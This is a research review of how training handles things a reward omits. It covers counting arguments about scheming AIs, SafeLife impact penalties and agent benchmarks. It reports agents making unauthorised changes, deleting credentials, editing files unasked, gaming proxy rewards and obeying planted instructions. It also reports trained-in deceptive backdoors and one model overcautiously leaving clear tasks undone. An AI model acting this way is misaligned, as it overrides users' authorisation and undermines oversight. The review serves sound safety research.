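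In that task, a policy that starts with 10 per cent of its accepted answers wrong therefore becomes more accurate at first, while one that starts with 30 per cent wrong becomes less accurate, even though the reward is the same for both. A penalty for moving away from the starting policy limits the improvement in the first case as well as the decline in the second.

No penalty that uses only the checker's verdicts can reliably do better. If the correct answers and the accepted errors swapped places, the training record would be the same, so a correction that reduces errors in one case would reduce correct answers in the other. Moya and colleagues instead audit some of the accepted answers to find out whether they are correct. In their experiments, including one with a language model, corrections based on these audits reduced errors and increased correct answers.

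A policy that imitates careful people can also be less careful than they are. Suppose a person never does a certain thing, but the imitation does it once in a million runs because its training data could not rule it out. A policy identical to the imitation then has zero divergence from the imitation but infinite divergence from the person. Cohen and colleagues suspect that something similar happened with the silent teacher. With a budget of 10 nats, a policy can always do something that Mixtral does in only one of 22,000 conversations, and they doubt that even one in 22,000 human teachers would keep saying nothing.

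They also prove a theorem about an ideal imitator that gives weight to every computable pattern, and more weight to those with shorter descriptions. When something unprecedented happens, this imitator must assign some probability to simple behaviour that people would never show. A policy can then switch to seeking nearly the maximum reward. The KL divergence this adds depends on how long it takes to describe the reward and the new event, among other things, but it does not grow with the time the policy then runs.

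No real language model is an ideal imitator, and Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment supports only part of the argument. In the experiment, silence was simple and needed little divergence, but the theorem concerns behaviour that is simple *because* it maximises reward. Cohen and colleagues propose an imitator that gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible hypothesis gives it, and asks for help when the hypotheses disagree. Nobody yet has a practical way to build one.

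### Counting the bad solutions

A measured KL divergence covers only the situations it was measured in. In an unfamiliar house, the robot's treatment of the vase depends on how its network generalises, and many networks that behave alike in training would behave differently there. Some researchers argue that a bad result is likely because there are many bad possibilities. Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* discusses one such argument about scheming, which is when an AI system behaves well during training so that it can pursue a different goal later. The argument is that many long-term goals could lead a system to scheme, while only a few specific goals lead to good behaviour without an ulterior motive, so in this sense the systems that training could produce include more schemers than non-schemers.

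Belrose and Pope (2024) object in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* that the same reasoning would predict that networks always overfit. They cite a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible problems, so the number of functions that fit the examples has about 430 million digits. A function picked at random from these would get a new problem right about once in 20,000 times, but the trained network generalised.

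Training can produce networks that fit their training data but fail on new data. Belrose and Pope describe networks that other researchers deliberately trained to do this. They fitted their training data almost perfectly but scored below 53 per cent on a test where guessing scores 50 per cent. Ordinary training reached 98.5 per cent, although the weights of the bad networks were usually close to those of the good ones. Training therefore doesn't pick at random from all the networks that fit the data.

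Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, agreed with that conclusion but argued in the comments that the essay counted the wrong things. Hubinger would count programs, giving shorter ones more weight. Suppose we fill a long tape with random bits and run it as a program. If a general rule for addition takes n bits, the tape begins with that rule with probability 2⁻ⁿ. If memorising the examples takes 2n bits, all the memorising programs together have probability 2⁻²ⁿ, no matter how many ways there are to fill in the other answers. With n = 20, the general rule is about a million times as likely as memorisation.

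Hubinger therefore sees networks' ability to generalise well as a reason to worry about scheming. Suppose that schemers and well-behaved systems need equally long descriptions of the world and of how to plan. Specifying the intended goal takes a further *a* bits. Specifying that the system has *some* long-term goal takes *l* bits, and the next bits on the tape determine which goal. If *l* is ten bits smaller than *a*, schemers are about a thousand times as likely as well-behaved systems.

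This argument assumes that training favours short programs and that *l* is smaller than *a*. Belrose answered that neural networks don't resemble random programs in any meaningful way. Hubinger called the preference for short programs a reasonable first approximation and accepted that critics could dispute the second assumption.

Carlsmith defended a weaker conclusion. If a town has 1,000 Chinese restaurants and about 100 others, we can reasonably take seriously the possibility that Bob ate at a Chinese one, even though he didn't choose at random. The same reasoning applies to training as long as we know too little about what training favours to dismiss the larger group.

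The argument continued in May 2026 with *Counting Arguments in AI Safety*, a forum post based on Bertrand's paradox. In the paradox, the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an inscribed equilateral triangle depends on how one picks the chord. It is 1/3 if one picks the two endpoints at random, 1/2 if one picks a point along a radius, and 1/4 if one picks the chord's midpoint. The share of bad AI systems similarly depends on whether one counts goals, programs or network weights.

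A commenter replied that friendly goals make up a tiny share of possible goals under almost any way of counting. The post's author answered that evolution produces legs easily, even though only a tiny share of the DNA sequences for an animal as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs. Both eventually agreed that counting provides some evidence but that the details of training matter more.

Experiments have not settled what training favours. Hubinger cites a study in which researchers trained language models to behave deceptively in response to a cue, and later safety training failed to remove the behaviour from the larger models. Critics replied that the researchers had trained the deception in deliberately, so the result doesn't show that ordinary training would produce it. Another commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay cites a game-playing policy that learned to run to the right instead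 of seeking the coin, because the coin was always at the right-hand end during training. Moving the coin in a few per cent of training games fixed this, even though many stranger rules would also have fitted those games.

The coin example supports Belrose and Pope for variables that change at least occasionally during training. To be reassured about variables that never change during training, we would also have to assume that networks generalise well in situations unlike their training. The classical theory that Sterkenburg and colleagues review assumes that new data come from the same source as the training data. A policy can break this assumption by its own actions, as the trained robot does when it walks 200 steps down the corridor. The stress tests by D'Amour and colleagues also showed that good generalisation on familiar data leaves much of a network's behaviour on unfamiliar data undetermined.

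### How much a small error in values costs

Even if training gives a system roughly the right goals, small errors might be disastrous. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, popularised the idea that human value is fragile, meaning that if an objective leaves out even one important part of what people want, a powerful optimiser may sacrifice that part and ruin the outcome.

The results on shared resources support this only if the omitted variable competes with the objective for resources, the system optimises almost perfectly, and the variable can fall very low. The size of the error also matters. In the website example, halving the weight of diversity and well-being reduced true utility much less than leaving them out altogether.

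Yudkowsky and Nate Soares go further and argue that systems trained by anything like current methods will have preferences very different from ours. They expect that once such systems are more powerful than people, the systems will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those preferences. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* objects that Yudkowsky and Soares rely on an analogy with evolution and never state their premises clearly or offer a theory that data could refute.

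Belrose and Pope also doubt that strongly optimising a flawed goal leads to elaborate plots. They imagine a hospital system that generates many plans for an operation and picks the one a classifier rates least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. They expect that, given enough plans, the system will pick one that exploits the classifier's errors, such as telling staff to clean the operating room constantly and never operate. This plan is far from a plot to take over the hospital, but it still reduces the number of operations, which the score leaves out, to zero.

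## What do side-effect benchmarks for reinforcement learning show?

Experiments can test what arguments about training do not settle. Researchers build a small artificial world, omit some of its contents from the reward, train an agent, and measure what happens to the omitted things.

### A box and a dish of sushi

*AI Safety Gridworlds* includes one of the earliest tests of this kind. An agent on a small grid has to reach a goal, but a box blocks the direct path. The agent earns 50 points for reaching the goal and loses 1 for each step. The quickest route pushes the box down into a corner, where it gets stuck permanently. Pushing the box to the right takes slightly longer, but the agent can still move it back. A score hidden from the agent subtracts 10 points if the box ends up in a corner. Two learning algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, earned high visible reward without regard to whether the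 box could be moved again.

Krakovna and colleagues tested agents with the same box and in their sushi restaurant. In the restaurant, the agent can reach its goal in the same number of steps whether or not it knocks the customer's dish off the belt, so the dish is a flat variable. The box's position is a coupled variable, because pushing the box into the corner saves steps. Scores ran from 0 for the unwanted behaviour to 1 for the desired behaviour, and agents with no side-effect penalty scored 0 with the box and 0.8 with the sushi. They had stopped exploring by then, so their remaining interference with the sushi was part of what they had learned. These results fit the theory well, since the reward pushed the coupled variable to its limit, while the flat one mostly stayed the same and sometimes drifted.

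To protect the box, Krakovna and colleagues proposed a penalty called relative reachability. If x is the current state of the world and d the default state, the penalty is the average over all states s of

max(R(d;s) − R(x;s), 0)

where R(x;s) runs from 0 to 1 and measures how easily the agent can get from x to s. For example, if a world has 100 states, and the agent could reach 80 of them from the default but only 60 of those from where it is now, the penalty is 0.2.

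A simpler penalty depends only on whether the agent can return to the default. It failed with the box because after any push the agent stands on the other side and can't restore the exact starting arrangement, so both pushes received the maximum penalty. Relative reachability penalises the corner more heavily because a cornered box rules out every arrangement with the box somewhere else. Agents trained with this penalty took the detour. However, the researchers chose the strength of each penalty by looking at the hidden score. The exact calculation also requires comparing every pair of states, which is impractical in a larger world.

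*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) added a puzzle in which an agent can collect coins sooner by pushing boxes into places from which they can never be moved. Much more capable systems still fail the original box puzzle. Gallego (2026), in *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals*, described it to two language models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, without mentioning safety. The quick route, which pushes the box into a corner, earns 45 visible points, and the detour earns 43. With a fixed instruction to reach the target efficiently, Gemini took the quick route in every attempt and Claude did so in most.

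Gallego then let the models review their attempts and write rules for themselves. They kept choosing the corner when they saw only the visible reward, but both usually learned to take the detour when they also received a one-bit warning after each dangerous step. The warnings had to be reliable. With false alarms on a tenth of the safe steps, Claude's hidden score fell from 43 to 35, the score for the quick route. A difference of two points was enough to determine where the box ended up, although an abstract grid gives a model little reason to think that anyone cares about the box.

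### A world full of things to break

Wainwright and Eckersley designed SafeLife to contain many things an agent can damage, whereas the box puzzle contains only one. A program generates SafeLife's levels at random. Each level is a grid of cells that are either alive or dead, and each cell has eight neighbours. A dead cell with exactly three live neighbours comes to life, a live cell with two or three live neighbours survives, and every other live cell dies.

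These rules make some patterns sturdy and others fragile. If an agent removes one cell from a two-by-two block and walks away, the missing cell has three live neighbours and grows back. A row of three live cells normally flips between horizontal and vertical forever, but if the agent removes any one of them, the other two die.

The agent moves one cell at a time and can create or remove live cells next to it. It earns three points for each live cell it adds in a blue goal area, one for each red cell it removes, and one for reaching the exit. It loses the points for any change that is later reversed. The unrewarded green patterns often lie beside the goals or between them. Some levels also contain spawners, which produce yellow cells at random.

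Wainwright and Eckersley measure side effects against an inaction default. They copy the starting board and run it without the agent's actions for as long as the episode lasted. Spawners make any single board partly random, so they run both versions for another 1,000 steps and record how often each square contains a green cell. The side-effect score is based on the smallest amount of work needed to turn one of these patterns into the other. Moving a cell by n squares counts as tanh(n/5) units of work, which is 0.20 for one square, 0.76 for five and 0.96 for ten. Adding or removing a cell counts as 1. They divide the total by the largest possible value for the level, which gives a score between 0 and about 1.

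Inaction can mean that an agent does nothing or that nobody deployed it. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) distinguishes the two because an agent's mere presence can have effects. In SafeLife, for example, the cells around an agent cannot come to life or die, so an agent can disrupt a moving pattern by standing next to it.

### Scores without a penalty

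Wainwright and Eckersley trained a small network with PPO to maximise the reward, then tested it on 100 fixed levels of each type. The average side-effect score on green cells was 0.35 when the task was creating patterns, 0.27 when it was removing them, and 0.62 when the agent only had to reach the exit. An agent would score roughly 0.35 by destroying a third of the green cells.

Wainwright and Eckersley attribute the early fall of 30 to 50 per cent in side effects to the agents learning to concentrate on their goals. They attribute the remaining damage partly to mistakes that disrupted the board, but mainly to the reward, which often favoured damage, as it did in the navigation levels.

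The reward includes no time penalty, but the training method creates one by discounting future reward by 3 per cent per step and moving the agent to a new level once it reaches the exit. A two-step detour round a green pattern therefore lowers the present value of all later reward by about 6 per cent. As a result, preserving any green pattern on the agent's route reduces its discounted reward, while preserving one in a far corner of the board has no effect.

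Wainwright and Eckersley did not measure how much of the damage came from mistakes and how much from destructive shortcuts to reward. The distinction matters because more training should reduce mistakes, but an agent that was better at maximising reward would take the shortcuts more reliably.

### When the penalty does the damage

The researchers also trained agents with a simple impact penalty. An agent lost a fixed amount of reward for each cell that differed from the starting board and got it back if it restored the cell. On levels where nothing changes unless the agent acts, the penalty reduced side effects but also lowered performance, which the table gives as the share of the task completed.

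| Penalty per changed cell | Creating: performance | Creating: side effects | Removing: performance | Removing: side effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.76 | 0.27 |
| 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.33 | 0.70 | 0.21 |
| 1.0 | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.70 | 0.19 |
| 2.0 | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.53 | 0.10 |

The researchers judged that a penalty of 1.0 gave the best balance, although they called the safety performance quite poor. It cut side effects by 40 per cent when the agent was creating patterns and by 30 per cent when it was removing them, with a modest loss of performance.

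In the navigation levels, which contain moving patterns, the same kind of penalty did not help. At a strength of only 0.1, the share of levels that agents completed fell from 64 to 6.7 per cent, and the side-effect score rose from 0.62 to 0.65. The board changed constantly by itself, so the agent kept losing points for changes it hadn't caused.

In removal levels with spawners, unpenalised agents scored 0.09 for disturbing yellow cells. This is no higher than the score when nobody touches them, because their random growth differs each time. With a penalty of 0.5, the score rose to 0.91. Each new yellow cell was a change from the starting board, so the agents destroyed yellow cells to bring the board closer to its starting state. The average episode grew from 131 steps to 988, close to the limit of 1,000, and damage to green cells fell only from 0.28 to 0.23.

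The original reward gave the agents no reason to interfere with the yellow cells. The penalty was meant to prevent side effects, but its badly chosen default made the reward depend on these cells and pushed the yellow score almost to its limit. The outcome also depended on the task, since the yellow score was 0.09 with the same penalty in creation levels with spawners. In the removal levels, a penalty of 1.5 ended the interference, but the agents then completed only 1 per cent of the task.

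### Preserving the ability to do other things

A better penalty would ignore changes that happen anyway and concentrate on those that are hard to undo. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, tested one such method on SafeLife. It is called attainable utility preservation, and it penalises an agent for changing how well it could pursue goals unrelated to its task. For taking action a in state s, the agent receives

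R(s,a) − (λ/N) Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s,a) − Qᵢ(s,∅)|

where R is the task reward, N is the number of extra goals, λ sets the strength of the penalty, and ∅ means doing nothing for one step. Qᵢ(s,a) is the total reward, with later rewards counting for less, that the agent could collect on extra goal i if it took action a now and then pursued that goal as well as possible.

Suppose there is one extra goal, λ is 0.1, and the agent could earn 10 on that goal after doing nothing but only 7 after crushing a green pattern. The penalty for crushing the pattern is then 0.1 × (10 − 7) = 0.3. The penalty for pushing a crate is very small if the agent can easily push it back. Yellow cells that grow by themselves appear whether the agent acts or does nothing, so they should not give it the same reason to fight the spawners.

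Designers can choose the extra goal without considering the green cells. Turner and colleagues let an agent move at random for 100,000 steps, trained a network to compress each view of the board into a single number, and used that number as the extra reward. They suspected that one arbitrary goal was enough because destroying a pattern makes many different goals harder to achieve.

The table compares their agents with agents trained by ordinary PPO on the same levels.

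| Task | Side effects, as a share of PPO's | Task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Creating, few green cells | 28% | Higher |
| Creating, more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Creating, with spawners | 39% | 11% higher |
| Removing | About 75% | About the same |

On the removal task, and on the creation task with more green cells, a plain penalty for changing the board reduced side effects further, but agents also earned less reward. On tasks with spawners, agents trained with this penalty wandered and usually earned no reward.

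The penalty's strength, λ, again had to be chosen carefully. The agents became more cautious as λ rose to 0.5, and at higher values they stopped moving altogether. Seyde and colleagues saw a similar result when they penalised simulated robots for effort.

On the levels with spawners, other policies earned more task reward than the ordinarily trained PPO agents, with less than half the side effects. The PPO agents were therefore not perfect maximisers, and much of the damage they caused gained them nothing. This helps to separate damage done by mistake from damage done through indifference. Turner and colleagues suspect that their penalty also happened to guide agents towards the task, which might explain the extra reward.

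Miret, Majumdar and Wainwright (2020), in *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)*, kept SafeLife agents close to a second policy trained only to avoid side effects. This resembles a KL penalty that uses the second policy as its reference instead of the starting policy. On removal levels with changing patterns, agents with an ordinary impact penalty caused few side effects because they did very little, while agents kept close to the second policy completed the task. The two methods gave broadly similar results on the other three types of level.

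A careful policy trained on one task could also guide agents on a different task without further training. But the policy had learned from SafeLife's own step-by-step measure of side effects, so somebody has to specify such a measure before the method can reuse it across tasks.

### More capable learners

These studies provide little evidence about what happens as learners become more powerful. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested this with nine flawed proxy rewards in four environments. Three were simulators of traffic, a pandemic and diabetes, like those Laidlaw and colleagues used, and the fourth was the Atari game Riverraid. Depending on the environment, the largest networks had 100 to 10,000 times as many weights as the smallest.

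Larger networks generally earned more proxy reward. Optimising five of the nine proxies reduced true reward, and in four of those cases the drop was sudden, as the agent switched to a different kind of behaviour. One traffic task again used average speed as the proxy. Small networks merged their car onto the motorway, which slowed the other traffic slightly, while larger networks stopped it on the slip road.

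That car's speed always affected the reward, and the proxy reward was highest when the car was stopped. The small networks left the car moving because they had not found this solution, so their behavior would have been a poor guide to what a larger network would do.

More capability didn't always cause harm. In Riverraid, one proxy rewarded the agent for staying alive while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game's score. Agents with larger networks flew better and passed more checkpoints, so their scores rose even though the proxy didn't reward score.

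Letting a traffic policy control acceleration more finely, another increase in capability, lowered the true reward but left the proxy about the same. More testing in the pandemic simulator, which gave the policy better information, had a similar but smaller effect. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem explains harm that frees resources for the proxy, but not harm that brings no visible gain, which could come from drift or a bias in the training algorithm.

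Pan and colleagues also tried to detect harmful policies by comparing their action probabilities with those of a trusted policy. Every method they tested did poorly on at least one task. On the merging task, a standard measure of the average difference in action probabilities was higher for a harmful policy than for an acceptable one only 53 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. This supports the argument that the difference between a policy's individual actions and a trusted policy's is a poor guide to its effects on the world.

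### Why the scores are neither zero nor one

SafeLife agents' average scores ranged from 0.27 to 0.62. Scores would be close to 0 if training left unmentioned things alone and close to 1 if it drove all of them to extremes, so neither description fits. The averages also don't show that agents affect each green pattern moderately.

A green cell is either alive or dead, so a moderate average score can come entirely from extreme outcomes. An agent that wipes out a quarter of the patterns and leaves the rest alone would score about 0.25. In the navigation levels, the scores had a standard deviation of 0.39, compared with 0.29 for scores spread evenly between 0 and 1. Many runs must therefore have ended with nearly all or hardly any of the green cells disturbed.

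The theory predicts something similar for a perfect maximiser. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that every attribute draws on the same budget, but in SafeLife only the patterns in the agent's way compete with its task. A perfect maximiser would destroy those patterns whenever doing so saved time and would have no reason to touch the rest, so its side-effect score would depend mostly on the level's layout. This fits the finding that side effects were highest in navigation, where the way to the exit leads through living patterns. The navigation agents also had no memory and often got stuck in loops, which may have added to the damage.

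The scores do not measure how bad the outcomes were. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that research on side effects measures change relative to inaction. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell instead compare the *value* of an outcome with the value before any optimisation. A side-effect score of 0.27 could accompany a large or trivial loss of true utility, depending on how much people value green cells.

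The early fall in side effects also shows how much the starting policy matters. Unlike a language model, a SafeLife agent starts out acting almost at random, and random actions in SafeLife break things. If side effects also fell by 30 to 50 per cent on the removal benchmark, where trained agents scored 0.27, the untrained agents would have scored about 0.39 to 0.54.

The agents therefore became safer as they moved away from their starting policy. An algorithm strongly biased towards that policy would have preserved their accidental side effects. In the linear control problem of Razin and colleagues, zero weights meant applying no force, so the starting policy was inaction. In SafeLife, a network with zero weights chooses evenly among its actions, several of which create or destroy life. Minimum-norm results offer little reassurance about side effects when the network with the smallest weights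 is itself destructive.

### Testing the overfitting analogy

Side effects that gain the agent nothing might be like the large weights that a linear model needs to fit noise. If so, research on overfitting suggests that they should be worst when a network has barely enough capacity to fit its noisy training signal, and should shrink in much larger networks or when training stops early. That research is about prediction, so applying it to side effects is an inference.

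A direct test would train many agents on the same levels while varying network size, the scale of the starting weights and the amount of reward noise. It would then measure flat variables on new levels. None of the studies described here did this. Wainwright and Eckersley used one network design throughout, and Gallego added noise to the warnings that language models received, without changing any weights.

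Pan and colleagues came closest, since they varied network size, training time and the quality of observations. However, they measured true reward instead of side effects, and most of their examples involve coupled variables. They describe larger networks as overfitting the proxy, but this differs from fitting noise. The network that stopped the car on the slip road had found a better solution to the problem as stated, so there is no reason to expect a larger network to get the car moving again.

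Turner and colleagues trained agents on 8, 16 or 32 levels, or on a new level in every episode, which is roughly like varying the number of examples in a prediction problem. If side effects came mainly from overfitting to a few levels, more variety should have reduced them, but they tended to increase. This is only weak evidence against the analogy, because total training time stayed the same, so agents with more levels had less practice on each. The agents with a fixed set of levels were also tested on the ones they had trained on, where overfitting would be hardest to see.

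## How often do language-model agents change things outside their task?

Unlike SafeLife agents, an agent built on a language model starts out behaving fairly sensibly. In the human text it was trained on, an assistant who moves one meeting usually leaves the others alone. If staying close to a good starting policy keeps side effects small, it should do so for these agents.

### A list of permitted changes

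*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) introduces SABENCH, a benchmark of 201 tasks involving email, calendars and tickets (records a company uses to track problems and requests). The researchers ran 11 language models once on every task, for a total of 2,211 runs. They instructed each model to ask a question if a request was ambiguous.

For each task, the researchers list the changes the user has authorised and separately define what counts as completing the task. A program then extracts every change the agent made, repeats them on a copy of the original records, and checks the result. No person or language model judges the outcome. Any change that isn't on the list counts as unauthorised, except for marking an email as read after handling it.

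In one task, the user asks the agent to answer a client's urgent complaint about a software fault. The complaint is in the inbox, and the ticket system has an open ticket about the same fault. The only authorised change is a reply to the client. Four of the eleven models sent the reply and then added a comment to the ticket. The program recorded the task as completed, with one unauthorised change that was visible only inside the company.

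The ticket is a flat variable in this task because commenting on it doesn't make the reply more likely to count as a success. The models may have learned to do this from human text, since support staff who answer a complaint often update the ticket too, but the study did not test this explanation.

### Completed tasks and unauthorised changes

Agents met the goal in 89.2 per cent of runs and made at least one unauthorised change in 15.2 per cent. Of the successful runs, 12.8 per cent included an unauthorised change. About half of the runs with such changes affected someone outside the organisation, for instance by sending a client an email.

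These averages combine clear and ambiguous requests. In 45 tasks, the request fits more than one record, as when a user asks the agent to forward Alice's email about a plan and Alice has sent two. The agent is supposed to ask which one, so any change it makes before asking is unauthorised. Agents made a change without asking in 38.8 per cent of these runs. The scoring also counts the goal of an ambiguous task as met whatever the agent does, which inflates the rate of unauthorised changes among successful runs. On the 156 clear tasks, agents made unauthorised changes in 8.4 per cent of all runs and 4.1 per cent of successful ones.

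The published figures imply that 85 of the 145 clear-task runs with an unauthorised change also failed the task. About 36 per cent of failed runs included such a change. Many of the unauthorised changes on clear tasks therefore probably came from mistakes rather than excessive helpfulness.

Guessing on ambiguous tasks could have a different cause. Suppose a developer gives an agent a reward of 1 for forwarding the right email and 0 otherwise, and ends the run if the agent asks a question. With two equally likely emails, guessing earns 0.5 on average and asking earns nothing. The reward therefore depends on whether the agent asks, and a perfect maximiser would never ask. This is only a possible explanation, because the study did not examine how developers had trained the models.

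The table shows six of the eleven models.

| Model | Goal met | Unauthorised change, all tasks | Unauthorised change, ambiguous tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 90.5% | 25.9% | 60.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 87.6% | 23.9% | 62.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.6% | 13.4% | 31.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.5% | 12.4% | 40.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.1% | 7.5% | 26.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.6% | 5.5% | 20.0% |

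DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 completed almost the same share of tasks, but DeepSeek made unauthorised changes three times as often. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most careful model, partly because it asked more questions. On 17.3 per cent of the clear tasks, it asked an unnecessary question and left the task undone.

When agents made unauthorised changes, they usually made only a few in a run rather than altering everything they could reach. The 337 runs with such changes contained 421 in total, or 1.25 per run. Extra email replies and ticket comments were among the most common. A single change can still do serious damage if it cancels a whole series of meetings.

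### Linked records

The researchers also varied how other records related to the one the user wanted changed. Agents made unauthorised changes about twice as often when records were linked or spread across several tools. The last column of the table is calculated from the published rates and the number of tasks of each kind.

| Arrangement of records | All tasks | Ambiguous tasks | Clear tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
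| Linked, such as a recurring meeting or an email thread | 22.1% | 76.1% | 8.5% |
| Spread across email, calendar and tickets | 21.0% | 62.2% | 6.9% |
| Within reach of people outside the organisation | 11.0% | 16.7% | 9.1% |
| Mostly isolated | 9.4% | 10.6% | 9.1% |

This seems to match the theory's prediction that coupled variables are harmed most, but the researchers call it an association, not an effect of the links. They wrote different tasks for each arrangement, and the categories overlap, so something else about the tasks could explain the difference. To test whether the links cause it, researchers could give agents the same request with and without a linked record.

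Agents were more likely to make unauthorised changes among linked records than among isolated ones only when the request was ambiguous. The evidence on ambiguous requests is limited. The researchers made four or five versions of each basic task, so the eight ambiguous tasks with linked records come from only two basic designs.

A link between records also differs from the shared budget in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem, because leaving a ticket alone doesn't use up anything the agent needs for its reply. Links may simply give an agent more opportunities to do something extra, or make it harder to notice that a request is ambiguous.

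### Permission and harm

SABENCH doesn't weigh unauthorised changes by the harm they do, so an unwanted comment on a ticket counts as much as an email to the wrong client. Which changes count as authorised is also debatable. Three people who had not worked on the benchmark judged 106 possible changes. They reached a clear majority on 78 and agreed with the program on 72 of those, but they were divided or unsure about the other 28. If only changes visible outside the organisation count, the overall rate falls from 15.2 to 7.6 per cent.

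Each model attempted each task only once, so the results cannot separate a stable tendency from chance variation between runs. The models are also several versions behind those in use in December 2026. All of them had been through several kinds of training, so the results do not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

The researchers also tested an instruction to ask before changing anything external or anything the user had not named. On 115 of the tasks, it reduced GPT-5.4's rate of unauthorised changes from 18.3 to 5.2 per cent, but goal completion fell from 95.7 to 79.1 per cent. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) describes a similar trade-off among agents that do favours for each other. A penalty for harming an absent team reduced the share of risky favours that caused harm from 43.9 to 24.1 per cent, but the rate of granting favours also fell, from 77.5 to 70.5 per cent.

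### The same model in different software

Coding agents can do more damage than office assistants because they can delete files and run programs. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested four such products on 500 harmless tasks. In one example, a user asked the agent to tidy a folder containing junk, project notes and the only copy of some login credentials. Three of the four products deleted the credentials.

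In a smaller set of 76 tasks, Qu and colleagues compared prompts that were identical except for a paragraph stating what the agent was allowed to touch. Claude Code running GLM-4.6 exceeded its task in 17.1 per cent of runs without the paragraph and in none with it. Agents can therefore follow a stated boundary but often fail to infer an unstated one. The effect was only 2.6 percentage points in the larger set, where other features of the tasks also varied, so its size depends on the tasks.

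The surrounding software made a bigger difference than the choice of model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 went beyond its task in 27.7 per cent of runs in Claude Code, with permission checks switched off, but in 1.1 per cent in OpenHands, which prompts the user before continuing. The model's weights were the same in both, so its KL divergence from its starting policy cannot explain the gap. Restricting which actions are carried out can prevent side effects without changing the model.

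In *CLAWSBENCH*, Li, Choe and colleagues (2026) also found that skill was a poor guide to safety, this time in a simulated office with email, chat and shared documents. With the same software, the five most successful models completed 53 to 63 per cent of ordinary tasks and took unsafe actions in 7 to 23 per cent of safety tests, but those that completed more tasks were not consistently safer or less safe. The unsafe actions include obeying instructions planted in a document, so these figures cover more than side effects.

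### Newer models

Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, tested three more recent models by continuing 100 real coding sessions from partway through. A language model played the user and simulated the results of the agent's actions. In one scenario, the user asked only "how" and "why" questions, so the agent had no reason to change any files. Kimi K3 edited, created or deleted files anyway in 31 per cent of sessions, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 15 per cent and GPT-5.6 Terra in 6 per cent. Some of these edits were minor. A person checked ten of the sessions and found that three of the flagged ones involved only comments or documentation.

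Moonshot, which develops Kimi K3, suspects that training on long tasks makes the model too proactive. If so, the reason may be that editing files earns reward on most coding tasks, and the model keeps the habit when a user only asks a question, where editing earns nothing. No controlled experiment supports either idea.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports how often two models caused unintended outcomes in realistic workplace software, where ambiguous instructions and similar-looking records made mistakes easy. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 18.8 per cent of cases and the newer Astra in 3.4 per cent. The rate of unauthorised transactions fell from 38.0 to 6.8 per cent. When the models were told when to ask for confirmation, as they are by default for users, the overall rates were 8.0 per cent for Sol and 3.0 per cent for Astra.

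OpenAI also replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff and had each model produce the next response. An automatic monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, such as deleting stored data without asking, in 0.135 per cent of Sol's responses and 0.063 per cent of Astra's. These rates are much lower than the benchmark rates, at least partly because the benchmarks include traps and count minor lapses. OpenAI says much of the misbehaviour in coding occurs because models are eager to finish the task and treat anything not clearly prohibited as allowed.

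Astra mentioned the possibility of a test in its reasoning on 9.6 per cent of the replayed tasks, compared with 2.8 per cent for Sol. On tasks where neither model mentioned it, Astra still received about 57 per cent fewer serious flags than Sol.

In monitored use of its Mythos 5.1 model, Anthropic found overreach in fewer than 0.01 per cent of completions and judged that the model was trying to finish the user's task, not pursuing a goal of its own. In 2026, laboratories disclosed cases of agents pursuing tasks recklessly in real systems, including an incident at the AI company Hugging Face that OpenAI discusses in its account of preparing Astra for release.

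### Before and after further training

Researchers would need to test the same agent on the same tasks before and after reinforcement learning to find out how it affects side effects. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) makes this comparison but measures activity instead of side effects. The agent averaged 31.3 tool calls per task before reinforcement learning and 40.9 after, and the number of calls that produced errors rose from 5.9 to 8.8. The researchers suggest that the reward favoured working through a problem more thoroughly.

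Making more tool calls could cause more side effects even if each call is no riskier than before. For example, if every call had a 0.1 per cent chance of causing an unwanted change, the chance of at least one such change per task would rise from 3.1 to 4.0 per cent. Training could also make each call safer or more dangerous, and counting calls does not measure this.

*Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) tests whether agents trained to act safely stay safe after further training that targets only helpfulness. The agents kept 84 per cent of their safety gains, which supports the idea that good habits survive when later training leaves them unspecified. However, the researchers used direct preference optimisation, which learns from pairs of better and worse responses and by design favours staying close to the starting policy. Reinforcement learning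 without a KL penalty might preserve less.

Developers can also reward a model for avoiding a particular side effect. OpenAI noticed that its coding models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across a user's edits. OpenAI therefore had a simulated user make conflicting edits during reinforcement learning for GPT-5.3-Codex, and rewarded the model for not undoing them. The model scored 0.88 for avoiding destructive actions, compared with 0.76 for the previous model. The two models may differ in other ways, so this training may not account for the whole gain.

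Explicitly rewarding a model for restraint can also affect how it behaves in new cases. In *When Models Edit Too Much*, Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) inserted bugs into 400 programs so that they knew the smallest repair for each. Even strong models often fixed the bug but rewrote far more code than necessary. The researchers then trained models to make smaller edits. Models trained with supervised fine-tuning overfitted to the kinds of bug in their training examples, while those trained with reinforcement learning did best at keeping edits small on unfamiliar bugs and preserving performance.
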